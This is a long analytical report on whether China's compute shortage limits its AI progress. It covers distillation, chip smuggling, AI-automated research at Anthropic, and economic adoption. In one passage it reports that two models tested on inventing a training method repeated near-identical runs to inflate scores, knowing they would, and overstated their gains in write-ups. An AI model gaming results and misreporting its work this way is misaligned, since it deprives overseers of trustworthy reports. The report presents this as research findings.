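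Distillation helps a follower less if it wants a model with broad abilities. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 84% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A version with 32 billion parameters came much closer, scoring 94% and 62%. A small distilled model can therefore look impressive on one kind of test while doing much worse on another. This is partly why Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. One of Epoch's better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used other methods, so the result isn't due to distillation alone.

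A saving of about three times would turn a tenfold compute shortage into a threefold one. By the calculation above, that means a delay of four to six months, which is shorter than most estimates of the actual lag. Shared algorithms and moderately useful distillation are therefore more than enough to explain what Chinese developers have done with a tenfold shortage. Secret methods or a huge hidden stock of chips aren't needed to explain it, although the estimates are too rough to rule them out.

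Distillation can't move a follower into the lead, because the follower needs a better model to learn from. It also can't replace all of the follower's own training. A model has to practice on problems and learn from its own mistakes to reason well in many settings, and the follower has to supply the compute for that. American developers could make distillation less useful by watching for suspicious accounts or by selling their strongest models only to customers they trust. While Anthropic kept the Mythos preview from the public, ordinary accounts could not collect its answers.

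### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese developers would be further behind if they had only chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that he was certain nobody was smuggling the company's chips to China. In December 2026 he told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

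Some banned chips seem to reach well-known developers. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers, which Bloomberg reported from documents that Moonshot disputes. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, far too few to train a frontier model but useful for experiments.

Renting compute abroad is a bigger and often legal route. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, have trained models in data centers across Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimates that China can access foreign cloud compute equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure would be over one and a half times OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025.

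If about a third of China's compute was smuggled and about a quarter is rented abroad, the two routes may supply roughly half of it, though the estimates are for different dates and can't simply be added. China also bought Nvidia chips legally, so its developers have almost certainly stayed near the frontier largely on American hardware. Their success so far is therefore weak evidence for Huang's claim that China could do the same with its own chips.

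Legal purchases have also become more important recently. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a chip about one generation old, to approved Chinese buyers. By January, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, whose combined compute IFP compares to that of one developer the size of OpenAI. Officials have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. If these were all H200s and all arrived, they would supply about half the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

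### What tighter access should reveal

Several of these routes became harder to use in late 2026. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips for overseas data centers that serve large Chinese customers. Downing reports that Nvidia told its cloud partners abroad to reserve at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s rose to $2.8 million. Ahmed also describes a crackdown on distillation. Beijing has added its own restrictions because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

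The high prices are evidence against the simplest version of Huang's claim, because companies that had all the compute they needed would not pay so much for more. But these companies may want more compute mainly to serve customers, in which case the prices are stronger evidence of a shortage of total compute than of any difficulty in training the best model.

New models will provide better evidence, but not immediately, because chips already in China will keep working and developers had already trained or planned many of the models due in early 2027 when the changes came. An effective crackdown on distillation should show up first, since a follower needs fresh answers from each new American model. The effect of losing rented compute would come next, as contracts run out. A drop in smuggling would take longest to matter, because it only slows the growth of China's existing stock of chips.

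Comparing Chinese developers with one another may be even more useful. Alibaba and ByteDance have relied on chips rented abroad, Anthropic has accused Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, and Z.ai has invested heavily in domestic chips. If ByteDance falls behind while Z.ai keeps pace, rented compute was probably important. If Moonshot and MiniMax fall behind first, distillation was probably important. The H200 licenses will make the comparison less clear, because Alibaba is an approved buyer and may use H200s to replace the chips it can no longer rent.

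Chinese developers have for some time had enough compute to train the best models of a few years ago, but they have not caught up with the leaders. This fits poorly with the idea that keeping up requires a fixed amount of compute that China already has. If Huang means only that China can train a model as good as the Mythos preview, he is probably right, but American developers will have better models by the time it does.

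The compute needed to match the leader keeps rising, as CSIS argued. OpenAI's stock of compute grew more than 16-fold in two years. But developers with a tenth of the leader's compute have stayed within about a year of the leader, when a hard minimum near the leader's level should have put them out of contention. Their progress fits Patel's view better than either kind of threshold. Less compute has meant reaching the same level later, at least while Chinese developers could expand their own compute quickly and learn from American models.

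Events in the coming year could change this assessment. If the American advantage in training compute doubles and Chinese developers lose most of their access to American models, the rough calculation above gives a lag of 11 to 16 months. If the lag is still six to nine months at the end of 2027, that would be good evidence that Huang was right about how little China needs. If one Chinese developer after another instead gives up training frontier models, the hard minimum that CSIS expects would look much more plausible.

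## Whether a lead of months can become a lasting one

Developers may stay a few months apart as long as people do most of the research. If AI does most of it, the pace of progress depends on how good the AI already is, so a small lead might grow by itself. This possibility is the strongest argument for the view that frontier training matters most.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Software efficiency doubles when the compute needed falls by half. In the simplest models of AI research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Those researchers then look for the next improvement, which is harder to find because people tend to find the easy ones first.

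The quantity r shows which of these two effects is stronger. It is the number of doublings in software efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, which halves the time:

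time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.85 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

Suppose two developers with equal stocks of chips hand their research over to AI six months apart, and each then takes six months to double its software efficiency for the first time. The table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

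| Time since the leader began | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 3.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 38 | 2 | 1.3 |

The follower is six months behind in every cell of the table. That lag represents more and more improvement when progress accelerates, until the follower's best model is far less capable than the leader's, but it soon hardly matters when progress slows.

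Taken literally, an r of 1.3 would produce infinitely many doublings within 41 months. In practice, r would fall as the possible improvements ran out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. The lead would then stop growing, though the leader might already have gained a lot from it.

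### Why estimates fall on both sides of one

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of diminishing returns in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. They also cite two studies of software, by Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, which suggest that progress would slow if the amount of research labor stayed fixed. Neither result rules out acceleration, because when AI helps to improve AI, research labor grows with every improvement.

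A rough estimate of r shows why the question is hard to settle. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That means efficiency doubled about 1.35 times a year. If research effort doubled every year, r was about 1.35. If effort quadrupled every year, the rate that *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports for that company, r was just under 0.7. So whether AI research would speed up or slow down can depend on whether research effort is measured in researchers, chips or a mixture of the two.

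Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents came into use. That is well below the threshold, but the figure has been rising, and the researchers do not rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

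### How well AI did research by itself in 2026

The formula for r describes research that AI does without waiting for people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Owen and Bye tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye chose two models that had not seen it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong older method to beat. The models had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

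Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models suggested otherwise in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. A developer that used such agents would have to check everything they reported. Owen and Bye then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training, but these still did not match its results. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. But the test covers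 only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents entire research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives unexpected data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU credits. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper from 1 to 6. The agents' papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

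The agents handled all the engineering, which surprised the project's collaborators. Beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents had poor judgment. They came up with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, then abandoned them after experiments too small to prove anything. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

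Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were grading AI's work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world slowly, are among the authors. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat of one experiment. A bigger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much of a leading developer's work is open-ended research. Much of it may consist of raising a known score step by step, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks.

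### What is happening inside the leading developers

Developers' own statements suggest that AI already contributes a great deal to their work. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude now writes much of it. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But OpenAI's researchers also had more compute by then, so AI agents weren't the only cause.

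METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has provided the best outside evidence. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

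METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up of AI R&D at Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

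Anthropic's public statements have been somewhat more cautious than its private ones. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

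These findings fit the failed research tests better than they may seem to. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% as long, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast, even if AI doesn't help with anything else. If engineering took no time at all, the project would still go only 2.5 times as fast. Developers could therefore have doubled their speed while still being far from a loop that runs by itself, and they could soon hit a limit unless AI's judgment improves.

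But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through growth in training compute as well as better software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software in turn depends on both research labor and compute for experiments. If these matter about equally, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees informally report.

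Research can go ten times as fast only if no more than a tenth of the work still moves at human speed. This is hard to reconcile with agents that can't tell a promising idea from a dead end. Anthropic's unreleased models may have much better judgment than those Kirgis and colleagues tested. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up in all their work very unlikely at the time. Something other than AI labor, most likely compute, may also explain part of the acceleration.

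So far, the acceleration has not clearly widened China's lag. Suppose Chinese models were seven months behind in October 2025 and kept improving at the old pace, while American models began improving twice as fast. The lag would have been nine and a half months by October 2026 and would reach fifteen and a half a year later. Recent estimates of six to nine months suggest that Chinese developers have also sped up, or that the American speed-up is smaller than METR thinks. But these estimates exclude models that American developers use only internally, and they are too imprecise to rule out some growth in the lag. By the end of 2027, the difference should be large enough to see.

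### Whether the loop can run without more chips

Even AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, as AI Futures argued. The group notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two inputs combine:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

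Doubling both labor and research compute doubles the speed of progress. With research compute fixed, ten times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 45 times as fast.

Such diminishing returns can stop the acceleration. Suppose r is 1.3 when labor and compute grow together. If only labor doubles, total research effort grows by 0.55 of a doubling, so r is effectively 1.3 × 0.55, or about 0.7. At 1.3, the leader would pull away faster and faster, but at 0.7 its advantage fades. For progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, r would have to be above 1.8. The required value is lower if each doubling in software efficiency more than doubles the useful research labor, as it would if the AI researchers became more capable as well as more numerous.

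The constraint is tighter still if chips and researchers can't substitute for each other. If every worthwhile experiment needs a fixed number of chips and all the chips are in use, extra researchers add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a real possibility. Human labor would limit progress in the same way if people still had to choose which experiments to run. A developer whose stock of chips stopped growing might also never discover methods that work only in very large training runs.

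Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, thinks the events at Anthropic have refuted the strongest version of the bottleneck argument (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He reasons that if compute were a rigid limit, progress should not have doubled when labor sped up but growth in compute did not. But he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always found the more plausible version of the argument, and that whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation "could go either way."

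Tadepalli questions the premise that only labor sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but chips are also used for experiments, which are separate from training. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by You's estimate, so it could have afforded the expansion. However, Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and a large total budget doesn't show how many chips went to experiments. Only Anthropic and METR have seen the figures that would settle the matter.

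If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's and Davidson's conclusions both become weaker. Less of the doubling would come from AI labor, and the doubling would be weaker evidence of what happens when compute stays fixed. How much of the doubling comes from AI labor seems to be the most important open question about the loop, and developers could help answer it by publishing how much compute their researchers use for experiments each quarter.

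To the extent that experiments need chips, the frontier view becomes a version of the total-compute view. Automating research makes chips more important, because they then run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Epoch AI expects that companies with plenty of compute may pull ahead this way even if the compute gap stays the same, since they can run more of the best models to speed up their own research.

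In a variant of the earlier example, r is still 1.3, but the follower does research at half the leader's speed because it has fewer chips. The leader reaches its fifth doubling after 22 months. The follower, which also started six months late, gets there 28 months after the leader. The late start accounts for six months of that gap, and the shortage of chips accounts for the other 22.

The two views remain partly distinct. The outcome in this example still depends on the compute that one developer can devote to research, not on the national total. The leader also needs a model good enough to do research. But a country that reaches that point first with few chips could soon lose its lead to one that arrives later with many more.

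### Research and the rest of the economy

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection. They argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from research.

Suppose research of all kinds makes an economy 1% more productive each year. Doubling the pace of research adds another 1% a year, so after five years the economy is about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been. Now suppose AI instead halves the labor needed for a fifth of all work. That frees a tenth of the workforce, and if those people are equally productive elsewhere, output rises by about 11%. Research is a small part of the economy, so even a large improvement in it takes time to raise people's incomes.

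The example treats research as a whole, but AI research is unusual because it improves the AI that does the other work. If this feedback loop accelerated for years, it could outweigh everything else. But better results in the laboratory may not carry over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code run faster, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could improve very quickly at the narrow ones with little effect on a hospital or a building site. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it can't show whether progress on broad capabilities has sped up as much.

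Broad use also helps research. Customers' payments buy chips, and their use of AI produces data that developers can learn from. If a shortage of compute is limiting research, a country that earns more from ordinary uses of AI can relieve that shortage sooner. A leader that used its best model only for its own research would give up some of the money that pays for the next one.

This objection is strongest when the goal is economic growth. A government worried about cyberattacks may care a lot about a narrow advantage in writing and breaking software, even if it never shows up in national income statistics.

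### How a growing lead could still end

A rival could steal the leader's model. A thief needs only the file that contains the model's parameters, often called its weights, to run it. In the accelerating example with equal chips, the leader is almost four times as efficient as the follower after two years. A theft would erase that advantage at once, because the follower could use the leader's own AI researcher. But the follower might soon fall behind again if it had fewer chips. The leader's next doubling would take about two and a half months, while a follower with half the research speed would need five. In the scenario by AI Futures, China steals American model weights but never fully catches up because it has fewer chips. That forecast depends on assumptions about chips, though, and a single theft at the right moment could be enough if the stolen model could already do serious military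 damage.

Methods are even harder to protect than models, partly because competitors can hire away the people who know them. If the follower always learned the leader's methods within three months and could apply them at once, the leader would be twice as efficient as the follower after two years, compared with 3.8 times in the original example. A lead would therefore still grow when progress accelerates, but leaks would make it much smaller. Anthropic evidently takes this danger seriously, since it told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

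Stricter secrecy could drive researchers away. AI Futures expects many would quit if a government moved them to an isolated military base and took away their phones. Automating research could make secrecy easier, because fewer people could take what they know to another employer or reveal it at conferences. But it would also concentrate more of the leader's knowledge in one file of model weights, making that file more valuable to steal.

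A rival might also try to stop the leader's project by sabotaging it or attacking its data centers, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. A six-month interruption is enough to cancel a six-month lead, whatever the value of r. But the rival would have difficulty knowing when to act. In the accelerating example, the leader's advantage stays below fourfold for two years and then grows to almost fortyfold in the third. A government that waited for clear proof might act too late, but acting on an early forecast might start a conflict over a loop that was about to slow down anyway.

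The leader could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to a call by the company's chief executive for developers to coordinate on a slower pace, and proposes to publish how much of the company's research AI performs. If every developer slowed down by the same proportion, the leader's advantage in capability would be worth just as much and would last longer. If only the leader stopped, a follower six months behind would catch up in about six months.

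## Whether chips or adoption limit the economic gains

If most of AI's value comes from ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett argue, a country's economic gain depends on how much of that work AI does. The total-compute and diffusion views differ on whether a shortage of chips or slow adoption by firms limits that amount.

### A rough formula for the gain

A simple approximation helps to compare a better model with wider use:

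gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of firms using it × cost saving on those tasks

The result is the share of the economy's costs that AI saves. Suppose one country has the better model, which can do 40% of tasks, but only 25% of its firms use it. Its rival's model can do only 30% of tasks, but 45% of the rival's firms use it. In both countries, AI cuts the cost of a task by 30%.

| Case | Tasks AI can do | Firms using it | Cost saving | Gain |
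|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 40% | 25% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Wider use | 30% | 45% | 30% | 4.1% |
| Better model, after a breakthrough | 80% | 25% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Wider use, after catching up | 80% | 45% | 30% | 10.8% |

At first the country with wider use gains more. Then a breakthrough doubles the share of tasks that the better model can do, and the country with that model gains more. The two countries gain equally when the better model can do 54% of tasks, because this is 1.8 times the weaker model's share and offsets the other country's 1.8-fold advantage in use.

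The last row shows why this reversal may be temporary. If the rival matches the new model nine months later, the leader will have saved an extra 1.5% of a year's costs by then. The rival then makes up that difference in less than four months. To stay ahead, the leader has to get more of its firms using AI or produce another breakthrough.

Chips affect the formula indirectly, through the adoption rate and the cost saving. If 45% of the rival's firms wanted to use AI but its chips could serve only 30%, its initial gain would be 2.7% instead of 4.1%, and the country with the better model would be ahead from the start. A shortage also makes AI more expensive. Suppose a task costs $100 without AI, and $60 of labor plus $10 of AI with it. If the price of AI doubles, the saving falls from 30% to 20%, and a gain of 3.0% falls to 2.0%.

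A country's total economic gains from AI can't show whether chips or firms are the limit, because either can keep the total low. Apart from chip prices, the best clues are whether suppliers limit how much customers can buy, and whether firms ignore AI they could afford or get little out of the AI they use.

### Signs of a chip shortage

In May 2026, CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* argued that chip production had become the main limit on how fast American companies could add compute. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, even though computing power normally gets much cheaper as newer chips arrive. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. DRAM is the ordinary working memory that manufacturers also use to build high-bandwidth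 memory.

Chipmakers' caution was partly responsible for the shortage of chips. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because they remembered earlier booms that had left them with idle factories. A new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC's chief executive didn't expect supply to meet demand until 2027, and the head of SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

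Developers use about half their compute for research and training, so they could bid up chip prices even if every bank and hospital had as much AI as it wanted. Limits on paying customers are better evidence than chip prices that ordinary firms are short of AI. CNAS reports that Anthropic had tightened its limits on Claude use at peak hours. The company's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months. At least some customers had found uses for more AI than Anthropic could supply.

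Chinese developers complain of shortages too. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng attributed the shortage to bans on advanced chips, and *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), the published text of the April testimony to Congress, describes Chinese startups as short of both compute and capital. But these complaints are about building models, so they are weak evidence of whether a Chinese factory can get enough AI for its daily work.

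Low prices suggest that China's chip supply can often meet its firms' demand for AI. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that Chinese developers charge far less than their foreign competitors. If Chinese firms wanted much more AI than the country's chips could supply, prices should rise. Low prices don't rule out a shortage, because fierce competition may be holding them down. But price probably isn't what keeps most Chinese firms from trying AI.

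### How many Americans use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers count different things. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest figure from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the bureau's approach with those of Ramp and McKinsey. Ramp, a payments company, looks for payments to AI companies in its own transaction data. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

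Estimates of how many workers use AI depend on how often someone has to use it to count as a user. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's third-quarter survey, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports another study that Gallup took part in. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer survey of 38,375 American adults. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a tracker that also estimates how much working time people spend using AI.

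| What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces that use AI in any business function | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four rich countries that actively use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Organizations worldwide that regularly use AI in at least one function | nearly 90% | Benaich |
| US employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
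| US workers who use AI at least monthly | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| US employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| US employees who use AI daily | 16% | Kemp |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% | Nordqvist |

Even results from the same survey may not be comparable over time. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% of these firms said yes (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Much of that jump probably came from the new wording. The later rise to 40.7% in October is more informative because the question stayed the same. On October 19, following an executive order, the bureau changed the question again to ask about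 "Super Intelligence or SI".

The Census figure is the best of these for American firms as a whole, but it gives a five-person shop as much weight as a large employer. Large firms use AI more, so the share of Americans who work at a firm that uses it is probably well above 25%.

The bureau's figures also indicate how quickly use is spreading. Firms' plans imply that the share will reach 28.2% in six months. At that pace, it would take about three years to reach 45%, the level of the wide-use country in the example. But Lichtenberg notes that the current share is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. If they exceed their plans by that much every time, use would reach 45% in under two years. Either pace is much faster than the decades that earlier technologies took in Ding's account, although a firm's first use of AI is only the start of adoption. Both are slower than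 China has been at matching American models, so a country that falls behind in use may need longer to recover than one that falls behind in models.

### Why wide use has brought small gains

AI has so far saved American workers only 2.2% of all working hours, according to the tracker that Nordqvist describes. If they spent 6.3% of their hours using AI, the same work would have taken 8.5% of their hours without it. That is a saving of about 26% on those tasks, close to the 30% in the example. The total saving is small because workers use AI for so few of their hours.

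Firms report even smaller effects. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But the survey dates from early 2026 or before, so it misses most of that year's growth in the use of agents.

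McKinsey's August survey is more recent and shows a similar gap. According to ZDNet Korea's *"AI로 일 빨라졌다" 80%…"AI가 이익에 기여" 37%뿐* (2026), eight in ten respondents who use AI said it made them more productive, but the share reporting that it contributed to their company's profits was the same as a year earlier. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) puts that share at 37%. Some of the saved time may go into work that customers don't pay for, or into longer breaks. Some of the benefit may also reach customers as lower prices, so the unchanged share doesn't prove that the economy gained nothing.

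This is roughly what the diffusion view predicts. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early doesn't save the firm any money until someone finds another use for that hour. The firm has to reorganize many people's work before thousands of such hours lower its costs or lead to a new product.

### Light users and heavy users

The shortage of chips and the slow adoption can both be real because a few heavy users need far more compute than everyone else.

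China probably has enough chips for light use of AI by its whole workforce. Light use here means 5,000 tokens of answers a day, or about 3,750 words, for each of roughly 730 million workers. With the model and chips assumed earlier for counting AI workers, this would take about 85,000 H100s if requests came evenly around the clock, or around 400,000 if most came in five busy hours. The larger number is about a seventh of ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's stock. Both figures leave out the compute needed to read the questions.

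Giving every Chinese worker an agent that writes 50 tokens a second throughout the working day would take about 73 million H100s, or 26 times the estimated stock. The same service for about 160 million American workers would take 16 million, which is most of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Few people use AI that heavily, but those who do seem to get most of the benefit. Lazer and colleagues find that the 9% of American workers who save eight or more hours a week with AI account for more than half of all hours saved. Agents are also spreading mainly in big companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of McKinsey's respondents at large organizations are scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

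It therefore seems likely that slow adoption explains why most firms gain little from AI, while chip supply limits the firms that use it most. Operating costs had already constrained the use of AI at 20% of organizations in the McKinsey survey, according to TechRadar's *Well it's about time*. That share should grow as more firms move from chatbots to agents. If chips become plentiful in 2027 and falling prices lead many smaller firms to adopt AI, a shortage of chips will have been holding back more of the economy than these surveys suggest.

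### China's AI Plus program

China's government has made wide use of AI an explicit goal. Its AI Plus program promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Much of the progress toward these targets could come from people buying new phones with AI assistants, so meeting them wouldn't show that firms had become more productive.

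Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers don't aim for AGI. Chan said that they and China's AI industry are more focused on "running several different AI races", for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. These races correspond fairly well to the formula. Efficient models make AI cheaper and let the same chips serve more firms. Adoption raises the share of firms using AI, and robots and vehicles add physical work to the tasks AI can do.

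Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered. China's priorities are partly a response to this, and they don't prove that China is ahead in the areas it has prioritized. Chan also credits American companies with spreading AI through the US economy.

Direct comparisons of use in the two countries give contradictory results. CSIS collected three of them:

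| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use overall, in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is well ahead in the first row, level in the second and well behind in the third. Some of the difference arises because surveys of companies tend to reach big ones, which use AI more in both countries. SAS also found American organizations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, though fewer of them used it at all.

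Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. The larger user base gives Chinese developers more customers and feedback, but the percentages better indicate how much AI could raise income per person. If American users have eight times as much total compute as Chinese users, as IFP estimates, they have about 21 times as much per user. The United States may therefore have most of the heavy users, even if China has many more light ones.

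Figures from China alone are hard to compare with the Census Bureau's. China Daily (2025) reported that 46% of surveyed Chinese companies were using generative AI at scale. Deloitte and HKU's *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) draws on just over 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44% of them at firms with more than 5,000 employees. It reports uneven results, though most of the executives planned to spend more on AI. These surveys don't show how widely China's millions of small firms use AI, and Ding expects adoption to be slowest among those firms.

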